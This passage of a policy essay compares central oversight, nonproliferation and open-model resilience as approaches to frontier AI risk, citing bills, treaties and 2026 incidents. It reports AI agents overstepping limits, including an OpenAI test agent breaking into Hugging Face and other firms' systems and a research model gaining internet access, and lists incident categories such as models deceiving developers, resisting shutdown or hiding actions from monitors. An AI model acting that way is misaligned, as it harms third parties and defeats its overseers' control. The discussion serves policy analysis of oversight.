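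The September accord has a similar structure but imposes no legal duties. Under it, each company should monitor its models during training and use. An internal team should check the controls, an outside auditor should assess them, and a board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Elon Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own.

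Gottheimer said in November that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. This objection has some force for cyberattacks and weapons, where the relevant knowledge is often secret, but less for failures such as a model deceiving its developer, which outside researchers can study without a clearance.

### The decision to release

The measures differ most on who decides whether a model is released. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of possible decisions, from unrestricted release to no release, and say release with safeguards is the likely decision in many cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would decide. It would have to explain in its framework how it used its test results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but it would not need anyone's permission.

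The June order doesn't require permission either. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Gottheimer welcomed the order the day it was signed but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

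Gottheimer's bill, introduced in November, would make the review compulsory. The developer would give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, and a substantial change to the model would require a new review.

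If the government missed its deadline, though, the developer could release the model. This would prevent an agency from blocking a product by being slow, but an agency with too few testers would approve models by default. It would probably fall furthest behind when several companies finished new models around the same time. A Senate proposal that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September would have let the government block an unsafe model outright, subject to challenge in court. Stan reported that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

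### Incident reports and the power to halt

No set of tests will find everything, so supervisors also need to hear when something goes wrong. Both the EU AI Act and SB 53 require developers to report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require reports on four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
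- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased

The fourth kind would exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it. Otherwise, companies that tested their models most thoroughly would have the most to report.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

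Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Department could order measures ranging from suspending particular accounts to a complete shutdown once it determined that an incident had occurred. Qualifying incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system concealing its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. It could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

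The department has firmer grounds for an order after an incident, but waiting for one is hard to justify if harm may come too suddenly to correct. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power addresses that concern better because it would let the Secretary act on an impending risk. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to decide how the two powers fit together, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

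A shutdown can cause harm too. If hospitals and power companies rely on a model, turning it off could start the kind of spreading failure that concerns Kasirzadeh. The Kill Switch Act would have the department consider this when writing its rules. One option is to ensure that companies can move operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been internally testing the agent's ability to exploit security weaknesses, and the agent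 used an unreleased model.

OpenAI later published an investigation, and two independent research firms published their own reports, as Forlini (2026) described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm on 27 June, weeks before the breach. Staff traced the suspicious activity to the agents but decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that the agents had also got into the systems of other outside parties, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

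The case for an outside supervisor is fairly strong here because OpenAI had a warning that Hugging Face could not have had, and other companies bore some of the consequences of its decision. A supervisor that received the warning might have stopped the test. But a duty to report would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the activity as an incident, and in June they evidently did not consider it that serious.

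The breach also shows why the stage at which oversight begins matters. The June order and Gottheimer's bill concern the period just before a release, and OpenAI had not yet released the model. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, but their bill might not have applied to the breach either. It excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast observed. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it covers internal use and its exception for tests applies to deception rather than loss of control.

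The breach was one of several reported incidents. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent had targeted an Australian government website. NDTV Profit reported that agents from several AI companies had hacked into other firms.

OpenAI's account of another model, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), supports the claim that tests can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had trained the model to work on long tasks and let a limited number of its own staff use it. The company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had not caught, and paused access. A government that ran similar evaluations might well have missed the same failures, so the episode supports continued monitoring more than a single review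 before release.

OpenAI has also stopped larger parts of its work. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it suspended one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause it held back the planned release of Astra 6.1 because the model had not met the company's safety standards in internal tests.

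An opponent of regulation could reasonably cite these pauses as evidence that companies will stop when they need to, even at what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Supporters of central oversight can answer that OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to resume, and that its rivals were free to carry on. A company falling behind its competitors may judge the same warning differently, and the accord gives nobody outside a company the power to order a pause.

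These incidents, none of which was a catastrophe, show that developers can be surprised by their models and can temporarily lose control of them. Both are steps in the argument for central oversight. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a single system could cause the abrupt, permanent disaster that defines decisive risk.

### Harm that no single model causes

Rules for individual models can miss harm that comes from how people use AI or how different systems interact. For example, the FRONTIER Act, like the June draft, sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, all from "a single incident". Ten related accidents that killed 20 people each would not qualify. A stock market crash might not either, because the bill does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

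In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, the attack on the power grids would probably meet the definition if a frontier model had carried it out, but the forgeries, job losses and surveillance that left society unable to recover would not. More thorough testing might not help, because two systems could each pass every test and still do harm together. Many systems would also fall below a compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately leave narrow models to other laws.

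They accept that their proposal has this limit. They write that frontier regulation should be only one part of a broader set of policies, and that governments should also urgently address the risks of AI systems already in use. The American measures leave some room for such policies. The FRONTIER Act, like the June draft, would leave laws on the use of AI in place. The June order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, and it sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find and fix software flaws.

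Central oversight can also reduce some accumulated harm directly. Many products run on the same few models, so a developer that corrects a fault in one model may correct it for banks, newsrooms and hospitals at once. Anderljung and colleagues class the ability to produce highly persuasive, personalised disinformation as dangerous, and a safeguard against it might slow the loss of public trust that does so much damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Such fixes would do little about mass unemployment, which could result from models that were safe, reliable and popular.

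Preserving the laws on how AI is used also doesn't make anyone responsible for tracking how separate harms combine. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send their incident reports to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them. Regulators of banks or power companies would have to rely on one of those offices to pass on a warning.

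## The case for nonproliferation

Central oversight covers how a company builds and releases a model, but a developer could pass every safety test and still lose the model's weights to a thief, or sell access to someone who wants to make a pathogen. Supporters of nonproliferation want governments to keep dangerous abilities from spreading in these ways by controlling chips, weights and access.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the position in detail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want to keep "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, from getting AI that could serve as a weapon or help make one.

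Supporters of nonproliferation would leave most AI unrestricted. They would restrict a technology only if it could cause a catastrophe and gives attackers an advantage over defenders. They think AI meets both conditions in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. A pathogen keeps multiplying while researchers look for a treatment. Power and water companies may leave known software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt service or the supplier has gone out of business. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much easier to defend.

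### Controlling chips, weights and access

Hendrycks and colleagues divide nonproliferation into compute security, information security and AI security. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Anyone selling such chips would need a licence identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there and supervise the disposal of old ones so that nobody could resell them.

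New firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, could make smuggling less worthwhile. A chip can estimate which country it is in by timing signals between itself and known landmarks. The firmware could shut the chip down in the wrong country, or whenever the supplier stopped renewing a cryptographic permit. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect perfect security from these features and would use them alongside export controls.

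The case for nonproliferation starts with chips because computation predicts a model's ability so well. Proponents cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that larger training runs have produced better models, but it does not show that a particular dangerous ability will always need a large run.

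Chip controls would achieve little if anyone could copy a finished model. Information security therefore aims to protect model weights and research ideas. Companies would give access only to employees who need it and watch for insiders who might leak weights out of conviction or under pressure from a foreign government. Governments would share what they know about hackers' methods and let companies vet their staff more thoroughly.

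Nonproliferation is meant to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that keeping out the most capable states could take years and would make American companies lose many of the Chinese researchers they depend on. They consider public release of a model's weights a potentially far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it would give terrorists permanent access to them. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

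AI security deals with people who misuse a model through the developer's service. Developers would train models to refuse requests for help with weapons. They would also filter requests and answers, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons. A virologist with a genuine need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret.

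Nonproliferation overlaps with central oversight, but Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to the licences that Anderljung and colleagues suggest, because they doubt that a licensing agency could keep up with changes in best practice. Under their proposal, the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause grave harm. This would give companies a reason to keep improving their safeguards, although the incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

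The paper's better-known proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", is about deterring superpowers. Any state that tried to dominate others through superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in an extreme case, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and could restrain the great powers much as the fear of nuclear retaliation did.

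*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "erosion of control" in which companies and armies come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, which is close to the disempowerment that worries Kulveit and colleagues. For this gradual catastrophe, it proposes better forecasting and a legal duty for AI agents to act loyally toward the people they serve, rather than nonproliferation or deterrence. Chip controls would do little about the problem, because the companies and armies involved would be legitimate buyers.

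### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants all countries, including the great powers, to stop developing AI toward superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so even a well-meaning government could destroy humanity by building one.

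The United States and China would lead the agreement, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) envisages other countries joining later. The two would form an Executive Council with the final say, while a technical body ran the system from day to day. The main limits apply to training:

| Training computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques on an approved list |
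| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for training computation and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, used about three times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation.

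Countries would have 120 days to find and start monitoring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. The threshold is based on the training limits. At low numerical precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could get around the threshold by linking several small clusters, which is one reason the draft would also restrict research on distributed training. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

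Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing, because people could still run existing models. They could measure electricity use or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the connections between chips to a speed fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

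Scher and colleagues were willing to let existing models keep running partly because, in August 2025, these models did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. They warned that more capable models would require more intrusive controls. AI agents now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so an agreement signed today would probably need those controls from the start.

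The draft would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues recognise that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, which would soon make any fixed limit too high. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, which may be few enough to track.

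Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb AI facilities in any country, even one outside the agreement, if there was credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its chip clusters first.

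The inspection system has a serious weakness. Inspecting a suspicious site would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a halt could work. They argue that armed forces want the very abilities it would forbid, and that each side would carry on for fear that the other was cheating. Their criticism applies best to pauses with no verification and no threat of force, and MIRI's draft, published several months later, provides for both. The draft does less to address the motives for continuing development, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. Both plans ultimately rely on the threat that a rival will wreck a dangerous project, though MIRI's would set rules for doing so.

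### The nuclear record

Supporters of both plans cite the nuclear regime as a precedent. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prevent this, and their cooperation led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

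The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to pursude disarmament and not to help other states get the bomb. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they do not divert material from civilian sites to military programmes. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

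| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Recognised by the treaty as nuclear powers | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China |
| Never joined, and built weapons | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Joined, withdrew and built weapons | North Korea |
| Built weapons, then dismantled them and joined | South Africa |
| Gave up weapons left by the Soviet Union | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Caught doing secret nuclear work while members | Iraq, North Korea and Iran, among others |

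Nine states have nuclear weapons today, while the treaty has 191 parties. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never built a bomb. The treaty's contribution to this is hard to judge, since Germany and Japan also had American protection.

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) judges the agency's inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. It also credits the agency with helping to reverse violations everywhere but North Korea. However, national intelligence services helped the agency with North Korea and Iran, and finding a violation did not always end it. North Korea left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two years after Chatham House counted Iran among the successes.

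An AI regime with this record would be a considerable achievement if the world could survive a few failures. The world has survived five states building nuclear weapons outside the treaty, but Scher and colleagues believe it would not survive even one superintelligence, so their draft requires much more than the nuclear treaty does. The engineered pandemic that Hendrycks and colleagues fear poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because a single terrorist group could start one.

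### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, so the states that control these materials largely control who gets the bomb. Advanced chips are the closest counterpart in AI. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that chips, like enriched uranium, are difficult to make, and that more computation produces a more capable model much as more fissile material produces a bigger explosion. Chips are easier to control than fissile material in one way, because engineers can design them to report their location.

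The American security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker chips.

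Chip smuggling is not a decisive objection, since Hendrycks and colleagues propose closer tracking because present controls are too loose. Rival manufacturers are a bigger problem. The United States and its allies cannot license chips they neither make nor sell, so China would have to run similar controls of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues think it might, because it has as much to fear from terrorists as the United States does. They point out that Washington helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse for similar reasons.

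The comparison with uranium also fits training a model better than using it. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but a single training run can supply any number of copies, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, point out that no company can detect misuse or enforce safeguards when someone runs an open model on their own hardware, and conclude that nuclear-style verification is no longer sufficient. They suggest taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, to give developers a reason to add safeguards or restrict access.

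Small data centres are also harder to detect. Scher and colleagues say that one with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, yet their own limit is 16. For small sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and police work. Nuclear-style inspections would therefore be much better at catching a state secretly training a frontier model than a terrorist group running a stolen one. This makes the nuclear comparison fit MIRI's argument better than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose main concern is terrorists.

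### The price of abstaining

A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power. Similarly, under MIRI's draft, members could buy AI chips and use existing models under supervision, while other countries could not buy the chips. But members would give up more than they do under the nuclear treaty. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. They also argue that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's strategic position, while the value of AI rises with its performance. A country that accepted a limit on training would therefore lose something with each improvement it gave up. The draft's exemptions for specialised systems would reduce this loss but not remove it.

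Hendrycks and colleagues ask much less of most countries, since legitimate buyers could still get chips, but they offer a pariah state nothing in return for going without chips. Their version is closer to an agreement among suppliers than to the bargain in the nuclear treaty.

Governments would also have to oversee the companies that develop AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that these companies can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. Pan and Cheng write that the nuclear agency has no mandate to monitor AI models and cannot update its guidance as fast as the technology changes. A new body could be given that mandate, and governments already inspect private companies. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear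 power plant.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on institutions that already govern particular uses of technology, such as medicines regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This approach would suit Kasirzadeh's sector monitors and makes sense for most uses of AI. It would do less about a terrorist group, which no regulator oversees. It would also do little about superintelligence, which Horowitz and Kahn call an unproven concept, though they accept that it might give its creator a lasting advantage.

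Hendrycks and colleagues present nonproliferation as a temporary measure, and they want to use the time it buys to stockpile protective equipment and secure critical infrastructure. Toner doubts that restrictions can last as dangerous abilities become cheaper to reproduce, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting access would make society more fragile.

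## The case for open models and societal resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put society's main defences "downstream" of AI models, in the email filters, hospital networks and laboratory suppliers that an attacker has to get past. Many supporters of open-weight models add that restricting them would destroy large benefits. The two claims support each other, since better defences make an open release less dangerous and defenders can use the released models. But a government could accept the first claim without the second, paying for better defences while keeping the most capable weights secret.

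### What open models offer

Open-weight models are usually cheap. Any company with servers can host one, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. A hospital or bank can also run such a model on its own machines without sending patient or customer data to anyone else. Chinese developers have gained most from the demand for open models. Their models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses a model from Alibaba in customer support and that the American company Anysphere built its main coding model on one from Moonshot AI.

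A downloaded model also keeps working if a government or developer withdraws access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Open weights appeal to businesses because nobody can switch off a downloaded model like this, but security officials worry about them for the same reason.

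The July breach at Hugging Face gave supporters of open models a good example. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but this required submitting real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

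The episode shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will handle dangerous material. It is weaker evidence that everyone should have one, because a closed developer could check defenders' identities in advance and give them fuller access. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for leading security firms, though a school or small hospital is much less likely to qualify.

### Why put the defences downstream?

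In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because owners first had to rearrange their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, particularly where mistakes could have serious consequences, which would give institutions time to adapt.

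Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, however. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a later essay, a criminal can use a new tool without retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator. Their case for downstream defences therefore rests on a separate argument, that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose an attacker wants to trick a company's employee into revealing a password. The attacker asks a model to summarise the employee's social media posts, and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and only the attacker's software combines them. A developer that blocked persuasive emails would mostly block marketing emails. Email scanning, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

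This reasoning suits phishing better than pathogens, since few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus spread faster. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the information is already online, so governments should control dangerous materials and equipment. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* likewise points to laboratory access, practical expertise and the screening of orders for genetic material as harder constraints than information. But this approach depends on those defences working, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite a long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics.

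They also object that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If society depends on a few companies keeping their weights secret, one leak can remove the protection. If thousands of products run on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Open release doesn't necessarily solve this second problem. The Manhattan Institute has counted more than 150,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family. Many of these may share a flaw, and Alibaba cannot force anyone to install a fix.

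Narayanan and Kapoor note that their priorities roughly match Kasirzadeh's concern with accumulative risk. Like her, they want several regulators rather than one in charge of everything. But they worry less about cyberattackers and more about companies and governments using AI in ways that deepen inequality or weaken democracy. They also doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence, so their case for resilience holds even if a society might recover from the collapse Kasirzadeh describes.

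### When is an intervention "extraordinary"?

In May 2026 the two published a sequel, also with the Knight First Amendment Institute, in reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, including keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm people anticipate rather than harm that has occurred.
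- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive measure would work. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention and American controls on chip exports a modest one. The June order to Anthropic, which came after their essay, has all three marks. It was based on anticipated misuse by foreigners, it applied to the developer, and it was issued as an unpublished letter, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model over an imminent risk has at least the first mark,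 but Congress would have to pass the act through the normal legislative process.

The second mark makes the most sense for misuse. After the Hugging Face breach, a restriction on OpenAI would have applied to the company whose own test had caused the harm.

The sequel describes nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on "a single chokepoint". Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium, and the techniques for building models are well known, so restrictions could delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. To delay it longer, governments would have to restrict open models, then perhaps access to closed ones, and possibly even the movement of researchers. A breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat these restrictions, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

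Hendrycks and colleagues also want to use the time gained through restrictions to strengthen defences, so the two camps disagree partly about whether a short delay is worth the drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think it usually isn't, based on the history of cybersecurity. Software that automatically searches programs for flaws has outperformed human experts for years. Anyone can download it, and defenders have gained more from it than attackers because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were painful, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger now. They propose AI-assisted security testing for these organisations, rewards for people who report flaws in their software, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology.

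### Can governments do it?

Resilience requires many institutions to act together. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to get warnings to thousands of hospitals and utilities. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is not known for doing these things well. They blame procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have accumulated over decades. Restrictions on AI companies are tempting by comparison, because a president can impose them alone and the companies bear most of the burden.

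This admission weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case more than they acknowledge. Restrictions should be compared with the defences that governments would actually put in place, since a well-designed programme protects nobody if Congress never funds it. They reply that better policymaking would also help with every later technology. That is a good reason to start, but reforming a government takes years, and they estimate that a dangerous ability may become widely available within months.

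### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to find downstream defences. It distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them from measures that reduce the harm those capabilities do. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from adapting to a warmer world.

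They trace harm through five stages. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Testing models and restricting access address the first two stages, while adaptation addresses the last three by helping society avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy its effects.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Governments can make the attempt less likely by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and by detecting intruders before they do any damage. If the group attacks anyway, utilities are more likely to keep the power on if they have already used AI to find and patch weaknesses and shared warnings with one another. If the power fails, hospitals need backup generators, and engineers need to have practised restarting the grid.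 Compensation can then spread the cost.

This is close to the trigger in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, and generators and practice drills might well shorten the blackout she describes. The public distrust and international rivalry that keep her fictional society from recovering would need separate measures. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to help people think of interventions and make no claim about how well any would work.

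"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking the results. Adaptation can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The paper therefore recommends that companies release frontier models in stages, to give everyone else time to prepare. Its senior author, Markus Anderljung, also led the 2023 proposal for frontier regulation, and the paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think most such controls do more harm than good.

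### Marginal risk and the advice of 2024

Debate about open weights in 2024 centred on marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older tools such as search engines. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for it that year in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst identifies a threat, estimates how serious it would be without open models, and considers the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and asks how easily society could defend against the increase. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

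The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a compatible conclusion in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

The test stops people from blaming open models for dangers that already existed, but its results depend on the baseline. If analysts compare each new model with those already available, every release may seem to add little risk even when ten releases together add a great deal. Vredenburgh found the same problem in judging one hospital system at a time. Analysts could avoid it by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date.

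The evidence has changed since 2024. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, wrote that an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Advice to monitor and stay ready to act does not specify what to do now, and American policymakers are considering several options.

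| Option | What it can control | What it cannot reach once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Unpublished weights, hosted models and chips | Copies already abroad, and misuse at home |
| Licensing of weights | A domestic developer's decision to publish | Foreign releases and existing copies |
| Tested release in return for an antitrust safe harbour | Companies that want the safe harbour | Other developers, and changes that users make later |
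| Procurement bans | Government agencies and their contractors | Private users |
| Outright ban | Law-abiding companies within the country | Foreign users, and criminals running private copies |

### Export controls

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A government can stop a company from publishing weights, limit the chips that foreigners would need to train a rival model, and restrict a model that people use over the internet, as the June order did. None of these controls can recall weights that people have already copied.

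Export controls would be awkward to apply to open models. Developers would have to check each customer's identity, which Just Security says would destroy the core of open access, and the controls would do little about misuse by Americans. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls that fail and relying instead on the companies that provide access to models. Those companies can watch for suspicious customers, but they cannot monitor a model that someone runs on their own computer.

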